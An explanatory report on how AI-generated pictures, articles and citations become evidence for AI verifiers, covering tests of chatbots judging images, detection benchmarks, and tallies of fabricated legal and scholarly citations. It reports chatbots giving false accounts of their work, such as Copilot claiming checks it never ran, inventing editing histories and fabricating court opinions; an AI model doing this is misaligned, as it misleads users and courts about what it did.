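# AI-Generated Material as Evidence for Other AI Models

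## How one model's output reaches another model as evidence

People who see a striking picture online now often ask a chatbot whether it is real. In many cases an AI model made the picture, and other AI models may have written the pages the chatbot reads before it answers, including the citations on them. Researchers in journalism, computer security and search engines study how one model's output becomes evidence for another, and each field uses its own terms.

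A generator is the model that made the picture, text or citation being judged. A verifier is a model asked to judge whether something is real, true or well supported, either alone or with search and other tools. One product can be both, as when OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT makes pictures and also judges whether they are real. A verifier's evidence base is everything it can draw on for a judgement, including the user's uploaded file, the web pages and databases it can reach, and whatever it learned in training.

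People tend to forget the role of training. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University showed seven chatbot models ten authentic news photographs. One showed Pope Leo XIV in the Vatican in May 2025. Most of the models identified the location correctly but misidentified the pope, usually as Francis, and then derived a wrong date and photographer from that error. The likely reason, though the Tow Center could not be sure, is that far more pictures of the earlier popes were in circulation.

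### The steps of a check

A chatbot with search first reads the uploaded picture, which most of the models in the Tow Center's test did by describing it in words. It uses the description to write search queries, and a search system then picks documents for it to read, a step known as retrieval. The chatbot compares what it has read with the picture, often searches again with narrower queries, and finally gives a verdict.

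One of the ten photographs, by Alberto Saiz of the Associated Press, shows people walking through flooded streets in Valencia on 30 October 2024. Perplexity, an AI search service, noted a Spanish-looking number plate, southern European house fronts and muddy brown water. It searched for floods that matched, then for photographers who had covered them, and correctly identified the city, date and photographer. This was the only one of the ten photographs it got right. Grok, a chatbot from xAI (now SpaceXAI), started from much the same details but gave too much weight to a T-shirt with "Venice Beach" on it, and placed the scene in Venice, Italy.

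Early in this process, a written description replaces the picture. A reverse image search looks for files that match a digital fingerprint computed from the picture's colours, shapes and textures, while a description in words matches a great many files. One OpenAI model mistook a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, since "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fits both. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, sometimes seemed to run a reverse image search, and it did better than the others. Only 14 of the 280 answers in the test had the place, date and photographer all correct. Chatbots have changed a good deal since 2025, so the sequence of steps is more useful than the score.

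A chatbot usually explains how it reached its verdict, but the explanation is also generated text, not a log of what the chatbot did. For a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft's Copilot reported checking the metadata, running three reverse image searches and looking through US copyright records. It had done none of this, and it concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the picture in Moscow.

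The evidence a verifier can retrieve also depends on when it searches. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, questioned Grok, ChatGPT and several of Google's Gemini models just before it published each fact check, and again afterwards. Before publication, three of the models called an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window real. Afterwards, with the fact check online, all three corrected their answers. *Attacks by Content* (2025), a paper on fact-checking as a defence for AI systems, points out that misleading claims often repeat, which makes old fact checks very effective evidence. But a fact check may not exist when a claim first appears, and until it does a verifier has to rely on whatever else is on the web.

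### An invented flood

Suppose someone asks developer A's image model for a picture of a flooded market street and gets a convincing one. A has attached a C2PA manifest, a signed record of the file's origin and edits in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A has also put an invisible watermark into the image. The person takes a screenshot and posts that, and the manifest does not carry over. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, format changes, resizing and screenshots as ordinary ways in which files lose such records. The watermark may well survive, but only someone with the matching detector can read it.

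Next, the owner of a small news site gives the screenshot to developer B's model and asks for an article. B's model writes four paragraphs about a flood, with a named town and a river. The article is new text, so the picture's watermark does not carry over into it. Nothing in the article shows that one screenshot was its only source. The prompt would show that, but readers never see the prompt. It is also not easy to mark the text itself as machine-written. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, note that signed metadata suits only a few kinds of text, such as PDF and Office files, and that paraphrasing can defeat any text watermark.

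Developer C runs a chatbot with search. When a user asks about flooding in the region, the chatbot finds the article and writes two sentences with a citation, which the user copies to a community page. The citation is accurate, but the article it leads to cites nothing, so a reader of the community page cannot tell that the story began with a picture.

Finally, a worried relative uploads the picture to developer D's verifier, which describes it in words, searches, and retrieves the original post, the article and the community page. The verifier then reports that three sources confirm the flood.

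All three derive from one picture by one model. This is a case of common origin, in which several apparently separate sources go back to a single source or model. C's summary is faithful to B's article, and B's article does describe the picture, so checking each step separately would find little wrong with the later ones. The mistake is counting the three as independent sources. *Attacks by Content* recommends outside evidence because AI-generated claims can imitate the style of true ones, and it cites the standard advice to people to look for several sources, judge how far to trust each, and combine the results. D's verifier followed only the first part of that advice.

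Parts of this chain have been seen in practice. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly found no such reports but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs. As evidence, it linked to fake news articles. Full Fact did not report whether people or models had written them.

### Four questions in one

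"Is this real?" sounds like a single question. It contains at least four:

- Origin: how did the file come into being, through a camera, a model or some mixture?
- Integrity: has it changed since a known point, such as the moment a news agency signed it?
- Event: does it show the event that people claim it shows?
- Statement: is the sentence that travels with it true?

A genuine photograph can get a false caption when someone repeats a chatbot's wrong answer about it. The news agency AFP (2025) reported that Grok had misidentified a news photograph from Gaza as one taken in Yemen. Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, made the same mistake, although Mistral trains it partly on AFP's articles.

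AI-generated material can also be accurate. For example, A's image model might also draw a chart of the river's level, using correct readings from a public gauge. That chart would be the only item in the bundle showing there was no flood, so a verifier that rejected everything synthetic would discard its best evidence.

In practice, verdicts tend to blur these questions. One of the clips in Full Fact's trial was real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, which people were sharing with a false caption. Gemini 3.1 Pro called it AI-generated. A reader would have been right to distrust the post, but only the caption was false. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) describes a different error. Novak had used Google's Gemini to make a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. When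 he uploaded the picture to Gemini, the reply correctly identified it as AI-generated or edited but invented an editing history, describing an "original photograph" from March 2024, without Grimace, that Novak could not find and that almost certainly does not exist.

The companies that build provenance tools claim less for them than users may assume. OpenAI warns on the help page for its checking tool that a positive result does not confirm that content is accurate, unedited or in the right context. Young and colleagues similarly point out that a valid signed record does not prove that the content is true, and that the record's value depends on how far one trusts the signer. They also expect most media to become a blend of real and synthetic material, in which case even the question of origin will seldom have a simple answer.

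### Different developers, and the same one

In the flood example, D had only a screenshot, so A was far better placed to determine where the picture came from. A could keep a log of what its model produced, and it controlled its signing keys and the detector for its watermark.

Developers do not generally pool their logs. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, explains that under the European Union's code of practice on marking AI content, logging or fingerprinting outputs is optional and needs a registry database. Detectors have mostly been separate too. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, surveyed the tools available in summer 2026 and found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each ran a detector for its own output.

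Some developers have begun to share detectors. Since October 2026 anyone has been able to use a Google portal that looks for SynthID, Google's watermark. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao as partners whose output the portal covers, with Apple to follow. But the portal does not cover output from non-partners. When Novak gave it a picture made with Grok, it found no watermark. Its message added that a non-partner might have made the image, but a hurried user, or a verifier that condenses the message, could easily drop that caution.

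The law helps only partly. Duties to mark AI content have applied in the EU since 2 August 2026, and European Commission (2026) lists Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral among the signatories of the code of practice. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that signatories promise to offer a way of detecting their content and to make their solutions work across different systems. D can use these detection methods, but neither the EU measures nor the other laws that Young and colleagues summarise, from California to South Korea, oblige A to tell D anything, so D's verifier has to know where to check and do so itself.

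The same failures occur when a company's tools assess that company's own output. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) reported that a chatbot failed to recognise a viral picture of a Filipino lawmaker as fabricated, even though it had generated the picture itself. When NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked ChatGPT about a video from Sora, OpenAI's own video generator, ChatGPT answered that the video did not appear to be AI-generated. When Novak's Grok picture was submitted to Grok from another account, Grok called it almost certainly synthetic but suggested that it came from other companies' generators. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, tested Meta's dedicated detector on 40 images from Meta's own generator. It recognised every original but failed on 55% of them after the reporters cropped them to between a third and a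 half of their size.

In these cases, cropping weakened a watermark or a chatbot gave an opinion that its maker's records could have corrected; no rival was withholding a key. Such failures are harder to repair when the models come from separate developers, and that separation is one of several causes.

### Contamination, and what the studies can show

Contamination means synthetic or leaked material where people assume there is none. Evidence is contaminated when a verifier retrieves the flood article and treats it as reporting. Training data is contaminated when the article ends up in the text a later model learns from, so that the model can repeat the story without searching. A test is contaminated when the questions or answers were already in the tested model's training data, or when a synthetic picture is among the examples that the test's makers thought were genuine.

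Researchers have studied these problems in quite different ways. Tests of chatbots in use, like Full Fact's, show that an error happens with real products and rumours. They reveal less about why it happens, and their error rates apply only to the claims and versions tested. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and OpenAI objected that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the files themselves.

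Researchers can count how much synthetic material has reached the record. *Synthetic Sources* (2026), for example, audits the citations of AI search engines for pages that AI wrote. Such a count is only as accurate as its method of recognising machine-written text, and a cited page may not have changed the answer.

Establishing cause and effect requires a controlled experiment. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) starts with 1,000 search queries and ten real web pages for each, then adds as many as twenty pages per query, written by OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, in successive rounds. Because the experimenters control the amount of synthetic text, they can trace its effect on the results, though that amount may not match what is on the real web.

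Checks for leaked or mislabelled items in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, show how far to trust a verifier's score. Security analyses of provenance standards, such as the one by Young and colleagues, describe what an attacker could do to a signed record and under what conditions, but not how often such attacks happen. For watermarks, theory can prove limits that hold for every scheme meeting certain assumptions, while attack tests measure how well one watermark survives one specific edit. The cropping test of Meta's detector is an attack test, and its 55% figure is for heavy crops of 40 pictures.

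## Tests of chatbots asked whether pictures and videos are real

Journalists and fact-checkers have run most of the tests of chatbots as verifiers. They give a picture or video to a chatbot, ask whether it is real, and compare the answer with what they already know about the file.

*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a NewsGuard test of three chatbots. NewsGuard's analysts picked 20 false claims from its database and made a video of each with OpenAI's Sora, which stamps its videos with a small logo that moves around the frame. They used a free online tool to make a second version of each video without the logo, then uploaded both versions to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. For each version they asked "is this real" and, separately, "is this AI-generated", so each chatbot gave 40 answers about videos with the logo and 40 about videos without it.

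| Chatbot (developer) | Failed without the logo | Failed with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 95% (38 of 40) | 30% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 92.5% (37 of 40) | 7.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | 78% (31 of 40) | 0% |

Much of the chatbots' success with marked videos seems to have come from reading the logo. They usually cited it as evidence, and its presence also seemed to prompt more thorough searches for fact checks. But Grok mistook the logo on a video about Chinese-made fighter jets for the name of a nonexistent broadcaster, "Sora News". Anyone spreading a fake on purpose can remove the logo for free, so the results for unmarked videos are more relevant. All three chatbots vouched for an unmarked video of a Delta Air Lines employee throwing a passenger off a plane over a "Make America Great Again" hat. ChatGPT and Gemini told the analysts that news sources supported a video of an immigration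 agent arresting a six-year-old.

NewsGuard counted refusals as failures because a refusal does not tell the user that the video is fake. This is a reasonable way to measure how often users get a warning, but it penalises a chatbot that rightly says it cannot tell. NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini, when asked about material said to show the war, correctly said that one image came from somewhere else but attributed it to the wrong military operations. Anthropic's Claude said it could not authenticate the material either way. Claude's answer was the most defensible of the three, but it would have counted as a failure under NewsGuard's rule.

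The rule probably made little difference to NewsGuard's totals. ChatGPT disclosed in only 2.5% of tests that it could not detect AI-generated content, compared with 10% for Gemini and 13% for Grok. NewsGuard gave no separate count of refusals. If the chatbots refused a verdict whenever they disclosed this limit, and never otherwise, leaving those answers out would put Grok at about 33 failures in 35, ChatGPT at 36 in 39 and Gemini at 27 in 36.

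A larger limitation is that every video was fake. A chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have scored perfectly, so the test does not measure how these products treat real footage.

OpenAI did not dispute the result. Its spokesman told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, but did not explain why its answers so rarely include this warning. Google replied that it had announced verification only for content made with its own AI. xAI did not respond.

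### Thirty-nine errors in five months

NewsGuard made its own fakes, whereas Full Fact tested claims already circulating in Britain. Full Fact's reporters asked chatbots a neutrally worded question about each claim and recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, starting in February 2026.

Those 39 are entries in a list, and many cover several models. Thirty-three date from before Full Fact published the relevant article and six from afterwards. By a count of the published list, 14 of the 33, fewer than half, concern fake or altered pictures and videos that at least one model took for real. Another 11 concern genuine pictures or footage that a model misidentified. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, described a Corpus Christi procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed an Armenian traffic jam at the Burning Man festival in Nevada. In two others, ChatGPT mistook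 scenes from a video game and an Egyptian television series for news footage. The remaining six concern written claims or documents.

Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its list. Even with that number, the rate would apply only to claims that professional fact-checkers had thought worth debunking, which are probably harder than the ones people usually ask about.

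When Full Fact repeated questions after publishing its fact checks, the models corrected some errors but not others. Every model that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration corrected itself. But two Gemini models still called an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still said that genuine footage of a market fire was AI-generated. Grok corrected a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly denied that he was mayor of New York.

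Google's complaint about outdated models has some merit. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in 11 of the 33 earlier entries and Gemini 2.5 Pro in ten, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro does better but still appears in seven. Google also said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, the chatbot consistently debunked them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Gemini could already find the fact checks online. A fair comparison would need claims that nobody had yet checked.

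OpenAI, like Google, objected to the use of the developer channel, which can differ from the consumer product. Full Fact accepts that it cannot tell which versions people are using in apps. OpenAI's objection to the use of links instead of files is stronger. Asked about an AI-generated picture of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro described it as the back of a bus, and ChatGPT as a car boot sale in East Lancashire. These answers suggest that the models may never have opened the picture. People do paste links into chatbots, so users could meet these errors, but they are weak evidence of how well a model judges an image it can see. The objection does not apply to NewsGuard's test, where the analysts uploaded the files and the chatbots still failed.

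### Real photographs called fake

The Tow Center's 2025 test used only genuine press photographs, so it could show whether chatbots mistake real images for AI-generated ones. CJR reported that each of the seven models made this mistake at least once, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high made it for six of the ten photographs. Some verdicts changed with the file format. A model might call a downloaded photograph AI-generated but a screenshot of it real.

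Naming the place, date and photographer was harder, and even GPT-5 got all three right just over a quarter of the time. The models did best on the place and worst on the photographer, and when they got the place wrong, they often got the rest wrong too. A model can score low on this task and still correctly identify a photograph as real, so the false accusations are the more serious result.

One of these accusations concerned a photograph of destruction in Gaza that a Reuters photographer had taken. In support, GPT-5 wrote that a thorough search had not found the image at Reuters or other agencies, and that the press would have covered such a striking scene.

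In June 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a photograph of National Guard members sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. Some users suspected it was AI-generated and asked ChatGPT, which told them it was fake. According to NPR, accusations against Newsom then spread quickly online, although the forensics researcher Hany Farid and his team authenticated the photograph.

A chatbot can also discredit a real photograph without mentioning AI. DW's *Fact check* (2025) examined two Associated Press pictures taken in Gaza in July 2025. Grok told users that one, of a girl begging for food, showed a Yazidi girl in Iraq in 2014. It said the other, of a mother with her malnourished child, came from Yemen in 2016. Many users repeated these answers as proof that people were misusing old pictures. DW found the first photograph with a reverse image search, and the agency's records gave the place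 and date of both.

People also mistake real images for AI-generated ones without a chatbot's help. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called the photograph AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that it was authentic. In Full Fact's trial, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake, accepting a fake picture of an Iranian children's funeral as real. A more suspicious verifier would have done better with the fake funeral but would also have been more likely to reject the photograph of the graves.

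### Searching for a description

Chatbots handle false written claims better than fake pictures and videos. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had shelled, every chatbot caught the error.

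A chatbot can search for a written claim using the claim's own words, many of which will probably appear in a fact check of it. Because a picture doesn't come with search terms, most chatbots search using a verbal description of it, which can lead to both kinds of error.

When a chatbot checks a real photograph of a bombed street by searching for "destroyed buildings, people on rubble", the search returns thousands of pages, and the few that the chatbot reads may not include the one with the photograph. If the chatbot then treats the missing match as evidence that the photograph is fake, as GPT-5 did with the Reuters picture, it will give the wrong answer. For an AI-generated video of a bombed street, the same search returns accurate reports of real bombing, which the chatbot may take as confirmation that the video is real.

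*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), documents false confirmations by the chatbot Grok. DFRLab collected Grok's posts on X from 12 to 15 June 2025 and used a classifier based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to identify nearly 130,000 about the conflict. When users asked about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok several times said that it appeared real and cited CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those outlets had reported accurately on the conflict, but their reporting did not show that the video was real.

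The researchers looked most closely at an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which had more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. At first, 31% of the replies said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Others placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes reversed its verdict within a minute. It also reported that the words "Gaza" and "Beirut Airport" appeared in the video, but the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Then X displayed a community note, a correction written by users. Grok began citing the note within about a minute and used it 67 times to call the video inauthentic, though a few replies still described the footage as real.

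The 31% comes from one video and is not Grok's error rate across the 130,000 posts, most of which the researchers used only to map topics. If a chatbot can confirm and deny the same video within a minute, other audits that ask each question only once may get a different score the next day.

Reverse image search doesn't require describing a picture in words, but it finds only pictures that someone has already published, so it can't match a new fake or a new photograph from a witness's phone. A description can help in these cases. CJR cites an investigation by Bellingcat, a group known for research with public sources, in which several ChatGPT models beat Google Lens at working out where a picture was taken.

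Even an exact match in a news agency's archive does not prove that an image is real. DW reported in March 2026 that the broadcaster RTL and the magazine *Der Spiegel* had received AI-manipulated images from reputable agencies. RTL got them through ANP, and *Der Spiegel* through dpa Picture Alliance, ddp and Imago Images. All four agencies got them from the French agency Abaca Press, which got them from an Iranian agency, SalamPix, so matches in all four archives would still have had a common origin.

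It is uncertain how much of the chatbots' failure comes from verbal search. The Tow Center inferred the process from the queries and reasoning that the models displayed, which may not match what they actually did. Outside testers also cannot turn off one step of a commercial chatbot to measure its effect.

### Receipts, damage photographs and identity documents

Companies also have to judge whether pictures from customers are real, such as a photograph of rotten fruit sent to get a refund or one of a dented car door sent to an insurer. These pictures usually haven't been published before, so a web search is little help and the verifier must rely on the image alone.

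In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef tested whether models could tell real photographic evidence from AI-generated images. They collected 200 real photographs in ten categories, including receipts, deliveries, spoiled food and car damage. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of each, and six image generators used the descriptions to make 1,200 synthetic counterparts. Four models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba then judged every image.

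None of the models in the newer test called a real photograph synthetic in 800 judgements. But they detected only 44% of the synthetic images on average, and just 5.9% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. They evidently called an image fake only when the evidence was strong. In the Tow Center's test, by contrast, every model wrongly called at least one real photograph fake. The newer test had models judge images of ordinary objects by their appearance, while at least some of the Tow Center's false accusations came from a failed search for a dramatic news picture.

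The models also rarely expressed uncertainty, choosing the "unsure" option in only nine of 5,600 responses. GPT-5.1 was right 29% of the time when it gave its highest confidence score, compared with 65% when it gave a middling one. In 96% of the cases where it called an image real, its explanation used stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of AI artefacts. One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A human participant rejected it on the grounds that nobody would serve the two together, while all four models called it real with high confidence.

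The 136 untrained people in the same study were right 64.8% of the time. They accepted some fakes, and they rejected 51.3% of the real receipts, often because of creases and warping that are normal for thermal paper. Three older classifiers built to detect AI images did worst, and the best of them caught 9.2% of the fakes.

Official-looking documents are harder to judge because their layout and wording can make them persuasive. For *SynCred-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to make 600 false notices, certificates, receipts, screenshots and similar items. They added 450 real images, some edited to balance the styles, and asked 15 models which images were AI-generated.

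| Verifier (developer) | AI-made items detected | Real items wrongly called AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 69.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 55.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 20.7% | 9.6% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 16.7% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B (Meta) | 86.3% | 79.6% |

The Llama model had a high detection rate only because it called nearly everything AI-generated. A business that processes thousands of honest claims would need to keep false accusations rare, so Yang and colleagues also compared the models with the false-alarm rate limited to 5%. Under that limit, the 15 models caught an average of 10.5% of the fakes. Three commercial AI-content classifiers averaged 57.6%, and the best, from the company Hive, caught 75.2%.

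Commercial chatbot models also caught fewer fakes when the generator had made the document look like a photograph of a screen or a cropped view, perhaps because glare or a missing edge could innocently explain small flaws. Both are ordinary things for a customer to send. When the models wrongly accepted a fake, 66% of their explanations mentioned its structured layout. These explanations may not give the real cause, but they are consistent with a model treating a document's professional look as evidence of where it came from.

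The evidence is thinner for identity documents. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) inspected documents made with publicly available generators and found that they imitated the general look of real documents but not their structure or forensic details, such as the textures left by particular printing methods and, in some documents, inks that glitter under normal light. He concludes that people may be overestimating the risk of forensic-quality fakes.

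That is reassuring where an expert examines the document closely, but his study was qualitative and did not test any deployed checking system. Many online checks work from an uploaded picture. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, notes that a fully synthetic document has no genuine paper or plastic behind it, which weakens checks that look for traces of tampering, print texture or holograms. The checker must then rely on whether the layout follows the official template and the fields agree with one another. Recent generators have been improving at this kind of text and layout. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a review of image generators, cites Chinese press reports from April 2026 of people editing images of identity documents by instructing a chatbot.

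The receipt study and the document benchmark tested general models on single images, not an insurer's or retailer's own system. Such a system might also check the customer's history, ask for a second photograph or read a file's metadata. A company that relied only on a general model looking at one image would miss most good fakes.

### When one company makes both models

Several of the press cases suggest that a company's chatbot can fail to recognise pictures from the company's own generator. AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, failed to recognise the fabricated picture of a Filipino lawmaker. Eugenio and colleagues traced the picture to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's own image generator. They also found a fabricated picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir, made with Gemini, that both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot called genuine.

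One image and two chatbots are too few to show whether it matters that a chatbot and an image generator come from the same developer. The receipt study allows a better comparison because all four models judged images from all six generators. The table gives the share of synthetic images each model detected, with same-developer pairs in bold.

| Generator (developer) | GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) |
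|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | **5.0%** | 24.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image (Google) | 1.5% | **7.0%** | **14.0%** | 1.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image (Google) | 17.5% | **58.0%** | **70.0%** | 15.5% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus (Alibaba) | 95.4% | 100% | 100% | **95.0%** |
| Flux-2-Max (Black Forest Labs) | 3.5% | 35.0% | 35.0% | 5.5% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 (Tencent) | 71.8% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 76.0% |

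Google's models were the best at detecting images from every company's generators, including Google's own. Gemini 3 Pro caught between four and five times as many images from Google's newest generator as GPT-5.1 did, and the ratio was almost the same for OpenAI's generator. If models were especially good at detecting their own company's images, the gap should have been smaller for OpenAI's. The document benchmark also suggests that models have no such advantage, since all its fakes came from OpenAI's generator and GPT-5.4 caught far fewer of them than Anthropic's models did.

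In an apparent exception, Gemini identified all five images as AI-generated when Chomnalez and Marchl tested it on pictures made with Nano Banana Pro, with the visible marks removed. Nano Banana Pro is the product name of Gemini-3-Pro-Image, and Gemini 3 Pro identified only 7% of that generator's pictures in the receipt study. The results probably differ because the Gemini app can run a detector for Google's SynthID watermark, whereas the model in the receipt study received only the image. Five images are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

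Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) offer some support for this explanation in *Beyond Generation*. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and ByteDance on 50 real photographs of faces and 350 synthetic ones. In a separate experiment, they compared Gemini's accuracy on Google-made faces with and without SynthID. Its accuracy was 10% lower on the watermarked faces, though it should have been higher if Gemini could see the watermark just by looking. The researchers suggest that embedding the watermark may smooth away some of the flaws that models use to detect synthetic images, but the drop may not hold up because the test used so few images.

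A chatbot's advantage in checking images made with its own developer's tools comes from access to the right detector, which another company can also offer. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* describes a picture that supposedly showed a player honouring the children killed in Minab. A SynthID watermark in the file identified it as made with OpenAI's tools.

These detection rates will soon be out of date, and it is hard to say whether they will rise or fall. The newest detector that Salamon and colleagues list in their October 2026 paper is GPT-5.2, and developers have since released both stronger verifiers and stronger generators. The four models in the receipt study detected 40% of the images from Google's older generator but only 5.9% of those from its newer one. Newer verifiers may not make up the difference. In the document benchmark, GPT-5.4 detected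 fewer fakes than the much older GPT-4o, but it also mistook only a quarter as many real images for fakes.

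## Fabricated citations and machine-written sources in the public record

A citation is easier to check than a picture because anyone can look up whether the cited work exists. Courts and scientific archives also keep public records, so researchers can later count the invented citations that got through.

The best-known count for courts comes from a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives his total as 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives a figure of 2,292 cases in more than 40 countries from the same month.

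*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, counts court decisions rather than filings. A decision qualifies if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material a model made up. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. When Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026, 1,492 of its 2,184 entries came from the United States. Of those US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Some entries record no punishment, and only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction.

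The database seldom shows whose model invented the citation. It lists the tool as "Implied" in 321 of the 587 entries about US lawyers and as "Unidentified" in another 145. ChatGPT or another GPT model appears in about 57 of the 117 entries that name a tool, but these models are very widely used, so the count is little evidence of which models invent the most citations.

Lee's (2026) British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, uses looser rules and includes suspected and disputed cases. Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI.

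### Fake cases in court

*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court, is still the most famous case. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. Their brief cited and quoted at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned these, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. According to Charlotin's entry, ChatGPT had written the copies too, and they cited more cases that did not exist. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

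The copies were no evidence that the cases were real, because ChatGPT had generated both the copies and the citations. ChatGPT could write a convincing opinion but had no way to add it to the court's own records, so a search there would have exposed the problem.

Specialist legal tools also hallucinate. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), which Hobbs and Hinson mention, a federal court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of nine citations from their firm's AI tool were found to be fictitious. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

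Lawyers may encounter fabricated citations without opening a chatbot. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court in London. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search, according to the passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

Charlotin's quarterly totals fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but the latest quarters are probably incomplete. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 dated to the fourth quarter, so some of the additions probably belong to earlier quarters.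 The database also includes a case only if someone noticed the fake and the court wrote about it, so it leaves out an unknown number of fakes that went unnoticed.

### Invented references in scholarship

Researchers can look for fabricated citations in scientific papers themselves, without relying on a judge to notice them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which hold preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, which holds journal articles.

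They searched for each title in an index built from the Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex catalogues and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove references to non-academic material and repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched, and searched for those in Google Scholar. Some real works still had no match, so the researchers measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and treated the excess as hallucinated, without calling any individual reference invented.

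By August 2025 that excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. PubMed Central accounted for nearly two-thirds of the August estimate despite its low rate, because it holds so many articles. The researchers had checked only a 10% sample of those articles.

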